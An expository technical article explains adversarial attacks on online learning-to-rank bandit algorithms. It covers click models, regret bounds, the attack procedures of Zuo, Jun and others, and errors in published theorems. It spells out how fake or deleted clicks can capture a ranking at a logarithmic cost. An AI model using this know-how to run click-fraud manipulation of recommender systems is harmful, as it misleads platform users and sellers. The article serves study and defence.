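# How many fake clicks it takes to capture an online ranking algorithm

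## How does an online ranking system learn from clicks, and how is a manipulation budget counted?

Online learning to rank is a branch of machine learning that deals with ordered lists, such as search results, recommended films or advertisements. An algorithm shows a user a list, records which items the user clicks, updates its estimate of how appealing each item is, and uses the new estimates to build the next user's list. Clicks are its only evidence of quality, so anyone who can supply or withhold them can influence what later users see. *Adversarial Attacks on Online Learning to Rank with Stochastic Click Models* (Wang, Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2023) connects this weakness to press reports of click farms, where sellers pay for fake clicks to raise their products in a shop's listings.

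*Adversarial Attacks on Online Learning to Rank with Click Feedback* (Zuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) and *Observation-Free Attacks on Online Learning to Rank* (Chattopadhyay, Karamchandani and Moharir, 2025) prove that, for some algorithms, an attacker can keep a chosen item in the list almost all of the time with an amount of false feedback proportional to the logarithm of the number of rounds. The two papers assume different attackers and count false feedback in different units, so their numbers are not directly comparable.

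### Rounds, items and the case of a single place

Suppose a platform has L candidate items and room to show K of them. The algorithm runs for a horizon of T rounds, each of which is one user session. In each round it shows an ordered list of K different items, receives the user's clicks and updates its records. With 10 items and 3 places there are 720 possible ordered lists, so learning about each one separately would be slow. The standard algorithms instead keep one estimate per item and fill the list with the items that score best.

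With K = 1, this is the multi-armed bandit problem, named after a gambler who faces a row of slot machines with unknown payouts. Each pull gives the gambler information about only one machine. Staying with the machine that has the best record so far risks missing a better one that had an unlucky start, but trying the others loses money whenever they are worse. A bandit algorithm is a rule for dividing the rounds between playing the machine with the best record and trying the others. Ranking is harder because when a user doesn't click an item in a list, the algorithm cannot always tell whether the user disliked the item or never looked at it.

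### Two models of what a user clicks

Each item $a$ has an attraction probability $w_a$, the chance that a user who looks at the item clicks it. The algorithm does not know these values. Chattopadhyay and colleagues derived a set of them from MovieLens, a public collection of film ratings, by counting a film as attractive to a user who gave it more than three stars. For ten films, numbered here from the most to the least attractive, this gave the following values:

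| Film | Attraction probability | Film | Attraction probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.336 | 6 | 0.105 |
| 2 | 0.204 | 7 | 0.099 |
| 3 | 0.163 | 8 | 0.090 |
| 4 | 0.125 | 9 | 0.086 |
| 5 | 0.112 | 10 | 0.082 |

These ten films will serve as the running example, with K = 3 places.

A click model describes which items the user looks at. In the cascade model the user reads from the top, clicks the first attractive item and stops. The user therefore reaches place $i$ only if nothing above it was attractive, and for a list $(a_1, \dots, a_K)$ the chance of a click at place $i$ is

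$$w_{a_i}\prod_{j<i}(1-w_{a_j}).$$

At most one click can occur per round, and the chance that the list earns it is $1-\prod_{i=1}^{K}(1-w_{a_i})$.

In the position-based model, the user looks at place $i$ with a fixed probability $p_i$, regardless of what is in the other places. The chance of a click there is $p_i\,w_{a_i}$. Several clicks can occur in one round, and the expected number of clicks is the sum of these products. The table applies both models to the list of films 1, 2 and 3. The position-based columns use looking probabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, from the simulations in *Multiple-Play Bandits in the Position-Based Model* (Lagrée, Vernade and Cappé, 2016).

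| Place | Attraction probability | Cascade: user looks | Cascade: user clicks | Position-based: user looks | Position-based: user clicks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.336 | 1.000 | 0.336 | 0.900 | 0.302 |
| 2 | 0.204 | 0.664 | 0.135 | 0.600 | 0.122 |
| 3 | 0.163 | 0.529 | 0.086 | 0.300 | 0.049 |
| Expected clicks | | | 0.558 | | 0.474 |

If the algorithm reverses the order of the three films, the cascade total stays at 0.558, because the formula for the whole list is a product and does not depend on order. The position-based total drops to 0.370, because the best film is now where few users look.

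The models also differ in what a missing click means. Under the cascade model, a click at place 2 means that the user rejected the item at place 1 and never reached place 3, and a round without clicks means that the user rejected all three. The clicks therefore always show which items the user saw and rejected. Under the position-based model, the third film goes unclicked in 95.1% of rounds, and in about three quarters of those the user did not look at it. The algorithm cannot separate these cases in any single round and can only correct for them on average.

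Both models simplify how users click. In *Cascading Bandits*, Kveton, Szepesvári and colleagues (2015) acknowledge that real users sometimes click several results, which the cascade model rules out, but they use the model because it is simple and fits click data reasonably well. Lagrée and colleagues tested the position-based model, in which an item's click rate is the product of one factor for the item and one for its position, on logs from a Tencent-owned search engine that showed advertisements in three positions. For eight queries, the click rates came close to this product. They estimated attraction probabilities from 0.004 to 0.149 for the advertisements, so most films in the running example do not have unusually low probabilities by comparison.

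Their algorithm also needs the looking probabilities as an input. Lagrée and colleagues argue that a platform can estimate them from old logs, because a page's layout changes much less often than its content. But Gauthier, Gaudel and Fromont (2020) say in *Position-Based Multiple-Play Bandits with Thompson Sampling* that these probabilities are very difficult to obtain in practice, and they designed an algorithm that doesn't need them. The theorems on the position-based algorithm below all assume that the algorithm has the correct values.

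### Regret and the notation for growth

Researchers judge a ranking algorithm by its regret, the expected number of clicks it loses by comparison with always showing the best list:

$$R(T)=\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big(f(\mathcal{L}^*,w)-f(\mathcal{L}_t,w)\big)\right],$$

where $f(\mathcal{L},w)$ is the expected number of clicks on a list, $\mathcal{L}_t$ the list in round $t$, and $\mathcal{L}^*$ the list of the K most attractive items in descending order. Under the cascade model films 1, 2 and 3 earn 0.558 clicks per round, while films 4, 7 and 10 earn 0.276. An algorithm stuck on the second list loses 0.281 clicks in every round, or about 141,000 over 500,000 rounds.

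The theorems describe how these quantities grow with T, mostly without giving the constants. A quantity is O(log T) if, for large T, it stays below some fixed multiple of log T (the natural logarithm throughout). It is Ω(T) if, for large T, it stays above some fixed positive multiple of T. Regret that grows this way is linear, as in the example just given, and the algorithm keeps losing clicks at a constant rate. A quantity is o(T) if its ratio to T shrinks towards zero as T grows, as it does for log T and the square root of T. "T − o(T) rounds" means all but a vanishing fraction of the rounds.

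Logarithms grow very slowly. At 500,000 rounds log T is 13.1, and at a million it is 13.8.

### The index of CascadeUCB1

CascadeUCB1, the algorithm that Kveton and colleagues proposed for the cascade model, gives each item a score and shows the K items with the highest scores. The score, an upper confidence bound or UCB index, is

$$U_a(t)=\hat w_a(t)+\sqrt{\frac{\alpha\log t}{N_a(t)}}.$$

Here $N_a(t)$ is the number of rounds so far in which a user looked at item $a$, and $\hat w_a(t)$ is the fraction of those looks that ended in a click. The square root is an uncertainty bonus that is large for an item with few looks and shrinks as looks accumulate. Kveton and colleagues set the exploration parameter α to 1.5, while Chattopadhyay and colleagues allow any value above 1. A new item with a large bonus gets a place quickly, but if users look at it without clicking, both its click fraction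 and its bonus fall.

The log t term can bring an item back after it has dropped off the list. With α = 1.5, an item with 1,000 looks and 80 clicks has an index of 0.080 + 0.118 = 0.198 at round 10,000. Suppose, for simplicity, that the lowest index in the current list stays at 0.21. While the item is off the list, its mean and number of looks do not change, but its bonus rises with t. Around round 78,000 its index passes 0.21 and the algorithm shows it again.

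One more look lowers the item's index again. If its mean stays near 0.08, t has to grow by about 1.1% before the next look, which takes about 900 rounds at round 78,000 and about 4,500 at round 400,000. Because the wait grows in proportion to t, every tenfold increase in t brings the same number of looks, here about 200. A UCB algorithm therefore gives each inferior item a number of looks that grows logarithmically with t, and it never permanently stops showing an item.

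The algorithm stops favouring an inferior item roughly when the item's bonus is smaller than the gap $\Delta_a = w_K - w_a$ between that item and the weakest item that belongs in the list. That takes about $\alpha\log T/\Delta_a^2$ looks. Over 500,000 rounds, film 4, with a gap of 0.038, needs about 13,600 looks, and film 10, with a gap of 0.081, needs about 3,000. Each look at an inferior item loses at most $\Delta_a$ clicks on average, so the seven inferior films together should lose about $\sum_a \alpha\log T/\Delta_a$, or 2,300 clicks. Chattopadhyay and colleagues measured a regret of 2,233 for CascadeUCB1 on these films without an attack, which is closer than we would expect from such a rough estimate.

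The rigorous result of Kveton and colleagues, with α = 1.5, is

$$R(T)\le\sum_{a=K+1}^{L}\frac{12}{\Delta_a}\log T+\frac{\pi^2}{3}L.$$

For the ten films, the bound is about 18,600, eight times the measured regret. Doubling the horizon would add 980 to it, whereas regret that grew linearly would double.

Even a better-designed algorithm must keep trying unpromising items. Kveton and colleagues proved this for cascade problems in which all the good items share one attraction probability $p$ and all the bad ones share a lower one. Any algorithm whose regret stays small on every such problem must, in the long run, give each bad item at least $\log T / D$ looks, where $D$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how easily data can distinguish the two click rates. With fewer looks, the algorithm could not rule out that the item was a good one. For film 4 against film 3, the formula gives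 about 2,300 looks at 500,000 rounds, compared with the 13,600 estimated for CascadeUCB1. A more efficient algorithm could therefore need far fewer looks, but the number would still grow with $\log T$.

### The index of PBM-UCB

Under the position-based model the algorithm cannot count looks, because it never learns whether the user looked. PBM-UCB, from Lagrée and colleagues, replaces the count with an expected count. Each time the algorithm shows item $a$ at place $i$, it adds $p_i$ to a running total $\tilde N_a(t)$. With $S_a(t)$ the item's clicks and $M_a(t)$ the number of times the algorithm has shown it, the index is

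$$U_a(t)=\frac{S_a(t)}{\tilde N_a(t)}+\sqrt{\frac{\alpha\,M_a(t)\log t}{\tilde N_a(t)^2}}.$$

Suppose the algorithm has shown film 3 a thousand times in third place, where users look 30% of the time, and the film has collected 49 clicks. The raw click rate is 0.049. Dividing the clicks by the corrected count of 300 showings gives 0.163, the true attraction probability. The bonus is larger in third place because users look there less often. At round 10,000, with α = 1.5, it is 0.39, against 0.13 for a thousand showings in first place. Since the bonus varies inversely with $p_i$ and with the square root of the number of showings, the film would need nine times as many showings in third place to bring its bonus down to 0.13. As in CascadeUCB1, log t raises the index of any item the algorithm leaves out.

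Lagrée and colleagues proved that this regret, too, is O(log T). In the notation used here their bound reads

$$R(T)\le C_0(\epsilon)+16(1+\epsilon)\,C(p)\log T\left(\frac{K}{\Delta}+\sum_{a>K}\frac{1}{p_K\,(w_K-w_a)}\right).$$

The constant $\epsilon>0$ corresponds to $\alpha=(1+\epsilon)/2$, and $C_0(\epsilon)$ does not depend on the items. $\Delta$ is the smallest expected loss from showing the right K items in a wrong order, and

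$$C(p)=\min_{1\le i\le K}\frac{\big(\sum_{j\le K}p_j\big)^2/i+\big(\sum_{j\le i}p_j\big)^2}{p_K^2}.$$

For the films and looking probabilities (0.95, 0.90 and 0.85) that Chattopadhyay and colleagues used, $C(p)$ is 9.8 and $\Delta$ is only 0.002. Even with ε set to zero, the logarithmic term at 500,000 rounds is about 3.3 million lost clicks. The best possible list would earn only about 321,000 clicks over those rounds, so the bound is uninformative at this horizon. The measured regret was 2,507. Lagrée and colleagues attribute the K/Δ term, which is the main reason the bound is so large, to limitations of their analysis. The theorem establishes how fast the regret grows but is not a guide to its size, and the same caution applies to the constants in attack theorems.

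### What counts as a successful attack

An attacker picks a target item, usually one that the algorithm would normally leave out. Zuo and colleagues call an attack over T rounds successful if the algorithm lists the target in T − o(T) of them while the attacker's total budget is o(T). The budget limit is necessary because an attacker who falsified every round could dictate the list, which would show nothing about the algorithm. Under this definition, as T grows, the false share of all feedback tends to zero while the target's share of the rounds tends to one. A budget proportional to log T easily meets the limit, since even the square root of T would qualify.

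Chattopadhyay and colleagues use the same standard for up to K targets at once. They add that if the captured list contains at least one item from outside the best K, the algorithm loses a fixed number of expected clicks in every captured round, so its regret grows linearly with the number of rounds. Under the cascade model, a platform showing films 4, 7 and 10 would lose half its clicks.

Wang and colleagues set a stricter standard, requiring the target to be in first place in T − o(T) rounds. This matters under the cascade model, where all orderings of a list get the same clicks, so even an algorithm with very low regret may keep shuffling the top places. They also require the false feedback to respect the click model, with at most one click per round in the cascade model and at most K in the position-based model. Two clicks in one round would immediately reveal the attack under a cascade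 model.

A place in the list does not make an item more attractive. Genuine users keep ignoring a dull film at the same rate as before, and the algorithm keeps receiving data on their behaviour after the attacker stops.

### Altered entries and fake rounds

Zuo and colleagues, like Wang and colleagues, count altered feedback entries. An entry records whether the user clicked one item in one round, and the budget is the number of entries that differ between what the user did and what the algorithm received. If a user clicked film 1 and the attacker moves the click to film 10, two entries change. In the position-based model, an attacker can change up to K entries in a single round.

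Chattopadhyay and colleagues count the budget in fake rounds, which are whole user sessions in which the attacker decides what is clicked and what is not. Each fake round uses one unit of the budget, even if it contains no clicks. An attacker can also falsify feedback by not clicking. In an example from the click fraud literature, a bot repeats a search that brings up a rival's advertisement and never clicks it, so that the advertisement appears unpopular. Xie, Wang and colleagues (2025) use this example as motivation in *Cascading Bandits Robust to Adversarial Corruptions*.

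The number of altered entries can be lower or higher than the number of fake rounds. Films 1, 2 and 3 draw no click from 44% of genuine cascade users, so a fake user who clicks nothing does what a genuine user would have done in 44% of rounds. Each of those rounds counts as one fake round but zero altered entries. However, one fake round can also alter up to two entries in the cascade model and up to K in the position-based model. A budget that is logarithmic in fake rounds is therefore at most logarithmic in altered entries, but the constants can differ by a factor of K or more, so comparing raw totals from two papers can be misleading.

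Xie and colleagues, who design algorithms to withstand manipulation, use a third measure, the corruption level C. It counts the rounds in which the feedback on at least one listed item, recorded as 0 or 1, is changed. Moving a click from film 1 to film 10 adds one to C, although it changes the feedback on two films.

### Attackers who see the clicks and attackers who do not

An observing attacker sits between the users and the algorithm. In each round, this attacker sees the list and the user's true clicks, decides what to change, and passes the altered clicks to the algorithm. Zuo and colleagues and Xie and colleagues assume this kind of attacker, as do Wang and colleagues in their click-falsifying attacks. The attacker is powerful because it can keep the same running totals as the algorithm and change an entry only when the totals make a change necessary. Few people outside the platform's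 own staff and systems can do this.

An observation-free attacker has no such access. Chattopadhyay and colleagues picture a group of ordinary users who coordinate their own sessions, perhaps to promote content they consider valuable but the algorithm neglects because it draws few clicks. Each member can click the target if it appears in their own list, but nobody learns what other users saw or clicked, so the group must fix its plan in advance. For the cascade version, the group needs to know K, L and T, the algorithm's exploration parameter α, and a number safely below both 1/K and the attraction probability of every item it wants listed. For the position-based version, it also needs the looking probabilities, which Gauthier and colleagues describe as hard for a platform to obtain.

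## Why does an attacker who sees the clicks need only about log T changes?

An attacker who sees the clicks needs to change feedback only in rounds where the algorithm shows a rival of the target item. A good algorithm soon shows items that draw few clicks less often, whether users or an attacker caused the shortage. The total change needed is therefore the number of times the algorithm shows rivals, multiplied by the amount of feedback the attacker must change each time. *Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits* (Jun, Ma and colleagues, 2018) worked this out for the multi-armed bandit, the case of a single place, and Zuo and colleagues later extended it to clicks and lists.

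Jun and colleagues had in mind large commercial systems in which separate modules choose the item, match the choice with the user's response, and update the estimates. An attacker who sees the clicks could sit between these modules.

### The cost when the attacker knows every click rate

Jun and colleagues begin with an attacker who knows how good every item is. Take the ten films with one place to fill, and let film 4, with an attraction probability of 0.125, be the target. Whenever a user clicks another film, the attacker deletes the click with a probability chosen to bring that film's click rate down to 0.025. Film 1 loses 93% of its clicks this way, and film 10 loses 70%. The algorithm now receives the data it would receive if film 4 really were the best film by a margin of 0.1. (Jun and colleagues assume rewards that can take any value, so their attacker subtracts a fixed amount instead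 of deleting clicks, but the accounting is the same.)

The algorithm's regret guarantee limits how often it shows rivals. Suppose its regret is at most C log T on every bandit problem, where the constant C depends on the problem. In the altered problem, each showing of a rival loses 0.1 expected clicks, so the algorithm shows rivals at most 10 C log T times on average. The attacker makes a bounded number of deletions for each of those showings, so the total is again proportional to log T.

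The UCB algorithm in these papers has an exploration parameter α of 2.25 when the rewards are clicks. With that value, the earlier estimate of α log T divided by the squared gap gives about 2,590 showings of each rival film over 100,000 rounds. The attacker would then have to delete about 2,700 clicks across the nine rivals, or about 3,300 over a million rounds.

Pushing the target up would take far more changes. To make film 4 look better than film 1, the attacker would have to add an average of at least 0.211 fake clicks per showing of film 4. If the attack works, the algorithm shows film 4 in nearly every round, so the attacker needs about 21,000 fake clicks over 100,000 rounds and 211,000 over a million. Jun and colleagues point out that the number of fake clicks in any such attack has to grow linearly with T, because the attacker must keep adding them for as long as the target is shown.

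Real attackers don't know the click rates. They could subtract the same amount from every rival's reward, but Jun and colleagues proved that this succeeds only if the amount exceeds the largest gap between a rival and the target. In their simulation with a gap of 1, subtracting 1.2 worked and subtracting 0.8 failed. An attacker who subtracts a very large amount to be safe changes the rewards more than necessary for every rival that is only slightly better than the target. The attacker can instead estimate the rates from the data the algorithm receives and adjust the attack as the estimates improve.

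### Keeping every rival a fixed margin below the target

Write $x$ for the target, $w_x$ for its attraction probability, $\hat w_a(t)$ for the average feedback that the algorithm has received on item $a$ up to round $t$, and $N_a(t)$ for the number of showings behind that average. With one place, the user looks at every item shown, so showings and looks are the same. In the attack of Jun and colleagues, each time the algorithm shows a rival $a$, the attacker lowers the reward just enough to ensure that

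$$\hat w_a(t)\le \hat w_x(t-1)-2\beta(N_x(t-1))-\Delta_0 .$$

$\Delta_0$ is a margin that the attacker chooses. The term β is an allowance for luck. For L items with 0/1 feedback it is

$$\beta(N)=\sqrt{\frac{1}{2N}\log\frac{\pi^2LN^2}{3\delta}},$$

and with probability at least 1 − δ, no item's genuine average over N showings ever differs from its true rate by more than β(N). The attacker subtracts β twice because luck can hurt in two ways. The target's average may be too high by β when the attacker uses it as a benchmark, and it may be too low by β when the algorithm next compares the two items. With both allowances subtracted, the rival's average stays at least $\Delta_0$ below the target's until the algorithm shows the rival again.

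The rival's showings are now easy to bound. The algorithm picks rival $a$ in round $t$ only if its index is at least as high as the target's:

$$\hat w_a+\frac32\sqrt{\frac{\log t}{N_a}}\;\ge\;\hat w_x+\frac32\sqrt{\frac{\log t}{N_x}} .$$

The averages differ by at least $\Delta_0$ in the target's favour, so the rival's bonus alone has to be larger than $\Delta_0$. Squaring and rearranging gives

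$$N_a<\frac{2.25\,\log t}{\Delta_0^2}.$$

Zuo and colleagues round the 2.25 up to 3 and add one for the showing in progress. The bound doesn't include the true click rate of the rival or the target, because the attacker has replaced the real gap between those rates with one the attacker chose.

By the same inequality, a rival with N showings and an average $\Delta_0$ below the target's cannot return before round $\exp(N\Delta_0^2/2.25)$. With $\Delta_0$ = 0.1, that is round 100,000 for about 2,590 showings, and every 518 more showings make the round ten times later. Because the wait grows exponentially with the number of showings, the attacker's budget needs to grow only logarithmically with T. *Practical Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits via Fake Data Injection* (Zeng, He and colleagues, 2025) proves a lemma of this form and builds its attacks on it.

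For general rewards with noise level σ, Jun and colleagues proved that the algorithm shows each rival at most $2+9\sigma^2\log T/\Delta_0^2$ times, with probability at least 1 − δ. The average amount that the attacker subtracts from rival $a$ per showing is at most

$$\max(w_a-w_x,0)+\Delta_0+4\beta(N_a).$$

The last term shrinks as the showings accumulate, so the change needed per showing falls to roughly the true gap plus the margin. In a two-item simulation by Jun and colleagues, UCB showed the worse item in all but two of ten million rounds, compared with 156 rounds without interference. The attacker made a large change near the beginning, when the algorithm has few observations, β is large, and the rule requires the rival's average to fall far below the target's. One huge negative reward lowers the average enough, and the rival's index takes a very long time to recover. Jun and colleagues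 also found that a margin that grows with the square root of log T makes the total change smaller still, but that again needs rewards without a lower limit.

### Why the attack fails on clicks, and how to repair it

A click is 0 or 1, so the attacker can only delete it or leave it. If the rule requires a reduction of 0.3, deleting the click removes 0.7 more than necessary, and leaving it breaks the margin. The rule can also require a reduction of more than 1. With ten items and δ = 0.1, 2β(1) is 3.4, so after one showing of the target the rival's average would have to be below −2. This is impossible because an average of clicks can't be negative. Jun and colleagues left bounded and discrete rewards as an open problem.

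Even later in the run, the rule can become impossible to follow. Suppose the attacker's cautious estimate of the target's click rate, the average minus 2β, is 0.20. With a margin of 0.1, a rival may keep clicks at a rate of 0.10, and after 100 showings it has exactly 10. Then a few users in a row ignore the target, and the cautious estimate drops to 0.18. The rival gets a click at its 101st showing, bringing its total to 11, but the new rate of 0.08 allows only 8.08. The attacker would have to remove 2.92 clicks but can remove only one.

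Zuo and colleagues solved this by letting the attacker keep using the old benchmark whenever the new one is out of reach, which they call conservative estimation. Write $b_x(t)=\hat w_x(t)-2\beta(N_x(t))$ for the cautious estimate, $S_a(t)$ for the number of genuine clicks on rival $a$ so far, and $D_a(t-1)$ for the number the attacker has already deleted. The excess is

$$\gamma_t=\Big[S_a(t)-D_a(t-1)-N_a(t)\,[\,b_x(t)-\Delta_0\,]_+\Big]_+ ,$$

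where $[z]_+$ means $z$ if it is positive and zero otherwise. In each round where the algorithm shows rival $a$, the attacker proceeds as follows:

1. Calculate $\gamma_t$ with the current estimate of the target.
2. If the excess is no larger than the current feedback (1 for a click, 0 for none), delete the click if there is any excess, and record this round as the latest benchmark for rival $a$.
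3. If the excess is larger, recalculate it with the estimate from the last recorded round, and delete the click if any excess remains.

In the example, the old rate of 0.10 allows 10.1 clicks after 101 showings. The 11 actual clicks exceed that by 0.9, and deleting the latest one removes the excess. One deletion is always enough, because with a fixed benchmark one more showing can raise the excess by at most the one new click. Zuo and colleagues prove by induction that the attacker never needs to delete a click that isn't there. The old benchmark is safe because, except with probability δ, a target average minus 2β will not exceed the target's average at any later time.

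### What the bound allows with ten items and 100,000 rounds

Theorem 1 of Zuo and colleagues covers a single place and 0/1 feedback. For T ≥ L and δ ≤ 1/2, with probability at least 1 − δ, the number of rounds in which UCB leaves out the target is at most

$$(L-1)\left(1+\frac{3\log T}{\Delta_0^2}\right),$$

and the number of clicks the attacker deletes is at most

$$\left(1+\frac{3\log T}{\Delta_0^2}\right)\sum_{a\neq x}\left(w_a-w_x+\Delta_0+4\beta\Big(1+\frac{3\log h_a(T)}{\Delta_0^2}\Big)\right).$$

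The target is assumed to be the least attractive item, so no gap in the sum is negative. $h_a(T)$ is the last round in which the attacker updated the benchmark for rival $a$. If that round was long ago, β is larger and the bound on the number of changes is weaker, but Zuo and colleagues show that the difference disappears as T grows.

With L = 10, $\Delta_0$ = 0.1 and T = 100,000, the bracket in front is 1 + 300 × 11.51, or about 3,455 showings per rival. Nine rivals allow about 31,000 rounds without the target, so the target is guaranteed to appear in at least 69% of rounds, well short of "almost all". Replacing the 3 with the 2.25 from the derivation lowers the 31,000 to 23,300. The share of rounds without the target falls as T grows. With the constant 3, the bound is about 37,300 of a million rounds (3.7%) and 43,500 of ten million (0.4%).

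The bound on changes is looser than the bound on showings. At 100,000 rounds, 4β is at least 0.226, so the bound on changes adds the true gap plus 0.326 for each showing of a rival. But a rival's clicks per showing equal the gap plus the target's click rate. Unless the target's click rate is above 0.326, the bound is higher than the number of changes needed to delete every click that rivals receive. For film 4, the bound is more than 10,000 deletions, while the nine rivals would receive only about 4,400 clicks in the showings that the theorem allows them.

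The theorem also needs the target's click rate to be above $\Delta_0$, a condition it omits. If no user ever clicks the target, the attacker can delete every click on the other nine items, but all ten then have an average of zero, and UCB shows each of them in about a tenth of the rounds, whatever margin the attacker wanted. Film 10 has a click rate of 0.082, so it cannot have a margin of 0.1 over any other film. Deleting every click on its rivals gives it a margin of 0.082, and each rival then gets up to 2.25 log T/0.082² showings, about 4,400 over 500,000 rounds. An attack on clicks is therefore limited by how often genuine users click the target, and the number of changes needed to promote an item that few of them like rises with the inverse square of that rate.

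Zeng and colleagues later made this condition explicit, requiring the lowest possible reward to lie some distance below the target's mean. They note that most earlier attacks assumed this by letting rewards be arbitrarily low. For convenience, they use a simple form of the condition that requires a distance of at least 3β(1). For ten items and δ = 0.1 that is 5.1, which no click rate can meet because click rates can't exceed 1. They also give a weaker form that has to hold only when the attacker acts. Under that form, film 10 would need about 7,000 showings before an attack could start. They also cite a 2026 result in which an attack succeeds even when the target's mean equals the lowest possible reward.

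Their main objection to the earlier work is that outsiders can register fake accounts but cannot overwrite real customers' feedback. Their attacker therefore leaves genuine feedback alone and adds false records. It waits until the algorithm has $\log T/\delta_0^2$ observations of a rival, where $\delta_0$ is their margin in rescaled units, and then adds a batch of the worst possible feedback on that rival. To lower the rival's average from $m$ to $\ell$, the batch must contain $(m-\ell)/(\ell-r_{\min})$ false records for every existing one, where $r_{\min}$ is the lowest allowed reward. Lowering a click rate from 0.30 to 0.05 takes five false rejections per genuine observation, and lowering it to 0.01 takes 29. The total is still proportional to $\log T$, but the attacker still has to know the rival's average at the moment of the injection.

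### Companions for the target in a list of K

When the list has K places, the attack by Zuo and colleagues protects the target and K − 1 other items picked at random. Once all L − K rivals are below every protected item, the algorithm has a complete list whose clicks the attacker can leave alone. If the attacker suppressed every item except the target, the algorithm would still fill the other K − 1 places with suppressed items in every round, and the attacker would have to keep deleting those items' clicks for as long as the algorithm ran. In the simulations by Zuo and colleagues, the changes this approach required grew linearly with T, and it still didn't capture the list. An attacker with several targets, up to K, puts them all in the protected set.

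The attacker has to keep each rival a margin of $\Delta_0$ below the weakest protected item. If a rival were below the target but above a companion, the algorithm would keep listing that rival in the companion's place, and the attacker would have to keep changing clicks. The random choice of companions therefore matters more than the theorems suggest. With film 4 as the target and K = 3, there are 36 possible pairs of companions, and 26 of them include a film with an attraction probability below 0.1, which puts a margin of 0.1 out of reach. An attacker with some idea of the click rates would do better to protect popular items. Films 1 and 2 would never lower the benchmark as companions, and as rivals they would take the most changes to suppress.

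Under the position-based model, PBM-UCB's uncertainty bonus depends on the looking probabilities. If the algorithm has shown a rival N times, the expected number of looks is at least $p_K N$, where $p_K$ is the probability that a user looks at the last place (Zuo and colleagues write $\kappa_K$). The bonus is then at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{(1+\epsilon)\log t}{2\,p_K^2\,N}},$$

and, as before, the algorithm can list the rival only while this is above $\Delta_0$. Theorem 2 of Zuo and colleagues follows. With probability at least 1 − δ, PBM-UCB lists the target in at least

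$$T-(L-K)\,\frac{1+\epsilon}{2\,p_K^2\,\Delta_0^2}\,\log T$$

rounds. The bound on the number of altered entries has the same form as in Theorem 1, with $\frac{1+\epsilon}{2p_K^2\Delta_0^2}\log T$ in place of the number of showings.

Consider an example with ten films, K = 3, $\Delta_0$ = 0.1, ε = 0.1 and T = 100,000. If users look at the third place 30% of the time, the theorem allows each of the seven rivals about 7,000 showings, or about 49,000 rounds in total. If users look there 85% of the time, the total falls to about 6,100. The totals differ by a factor of eight because the bound depends on the square of $p_K$, the probability that users look at the third place.

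The number of changes the attacker needs doesn't grow that fast, because a rival in a place that few users look at also draws few clicks to delete. The formula for the bonus implies that a rival collects at most $(1+\epsilon)\log T/(2p_K\Delta_0^2)$ expected looks before it drops out, with a single factor of $p_K$. For the 30% case this is about 2,100 looks per rival. With film 4 as the target and films 1 and 2 as companions, the seven remaining films would draw about 1,600 clicks in total, so the attack alters at most about 1,600 entries. Zuo and colleagues conclude that their position-based attack may need more changes by a factor of $1/p_K^2$, which is true of their bound but overstates how the number of changes depends on $p_K$.

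### Moving clicks under the cascade model

Under the cascade model, deleting a click also changes what the algorithm infers about the items below it. Suppose the list is film 3, film 1, film 5, where film 1 is a protected companion, and the user clicks film 3. The algorithm would normally record a click on film 3 and nothing about the other two. If the attacker only deletes the click, the algorithm records that the user rejected all three films, including the companion. To avoid this, the attacker moves the click to the first protected item further down. The algorithm then records a rejection of film 3 and a click on film 1, which is a valid round in the cascade model. If there is no protected item below, the attacker deletes the click, which adds rejections only for rivals.

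Moving a click changes two entries, since it deletes one click and adds another. Zuo and colleagues count both changes in their definition of cost, but their proof bounds only the deletions. Their explicit cost bound for the cascade attack can therefore be too low by up to a factor of two. This does not affect the growth with log T.

The proof needs an additional step too, because a user may never reach a listed item. The margin argument limits the number of looks at a rival, but not directly the number of rounds in which the rival takes up a place. Zuo and colleagues get from one to the other through regret. In the altered problem the protected items are the best ones, and every rival is worse by at least $\Delta_0$. If each listing of a rival loses at least $p^*\Delta_0$ expected clicks, and Kveton and colleagues bound the regret due to each rival by $12\log T/\Delta_0$ (leaving out a small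 constant), then the expected number of listings is at most the second quantity divided by the first. This gives Theorem 3, in which CascadeUCB1 lists the target in at least

$$T-(L-K)\,\frac{12}{p^*\Delta_0^2}\,\log T$$

rounds in expectation.

Zuo and colleagues define $p^*$ as the product of the attraction probabilities of the first K − 1 items, $w_1w_2\cdots w_{K-1}$, which seems to be a mistake. If a rival that is worse by $\Delta_0$ replaces a protected item, the chance of a click on the list falls by $\Delta_0$ times the probability that the user clicks none of the other K − 1 items. That probability is a product of terms $(1-w)$, and the corresponding constant in Kveton and colleagues' regret analysis is $(1-w_1)^{K-1}$. The preprint and the published NeurIPS version give the same definition of $p^*$, and the published version also attributes Theorem 3 to the wrong algorithm (the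 position-based attack).

How much the error matters depends on the click rates. With film 4 as the target and films 1 and 2 as companions, the printed $p^*$ is 0.069 and the corrected one is 0.529. For $\Delta_0$ = 0.1 and a million rounds, the printed theorem is true but too weak to guarantee anything, because it allows 1.7 million rounds without the target. The corrected version allows about 220,000. For very attractive items, the printed bound is too low. If two companions each have an attraction probability of 0.9, the printed $p^*$ is 0.81 where 0.01 is correct, so the printed bound on rounds without the target is 1/81 of what the proof supports.

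The sums in the cost bounds have a similar problem. Theorem 3 and the long-run limits in Theorems 1 and 2 add up the costs over items $a<K$, while the summary table at the front of the paper uses $a<L$. Only the second range covers all the rivals. With ten items and three places, the first range would include two items, but the attacker has to suppress seven. This is probably because Zuo and colleagues adapted a proof by Jun and colleagues, who use K for the total number of items.

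Counting looks directly gives a lower figure than Theorem 3 and doesn't need the regret bound, which Kveton and colleagues proved for independent clicks at fixed rates, not for feedback that an attacker adjusts during the run. By the margin argument, with their α of 1.5, CascadeUCB1 stops listing a rival after about $1.5\log T/\Delta_0^2$ looks, or 2,070 over a million rounds. Even with films 1 and 2 above the rival, a user reaches it with probability 0.529, so on average the algorithm lists it at most about 3,900 times before it gets that many looks. For seven rivals, that is at most about 27,500 rounds, an eighth of the corrected figure from Theorem 3.

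Both routes assume that the margin holds throughout, which may not be true in the cascade attack. An old benchmark was safe because the target's record was genuine, but moved clicks inflate the records of the protected items. This happens mostly early in the run, when the attacker deletes most of the clicks on rivals. As the attacker intervenes less often, those averages fall towards the true rates, possibly below a benchmark recorded while they were inflated. A rival could then keep more clicks than the margin permits. Zuo and colleagues argue only that a higher average for a protected item doesn't hurt the attack, and they don't address the later decline. Their attack did capture CascadeUCB1 in simulations, so the problem may affect only the proof. An attacker could also avoid it by calculating the benchmarks from genuine clicks alone.

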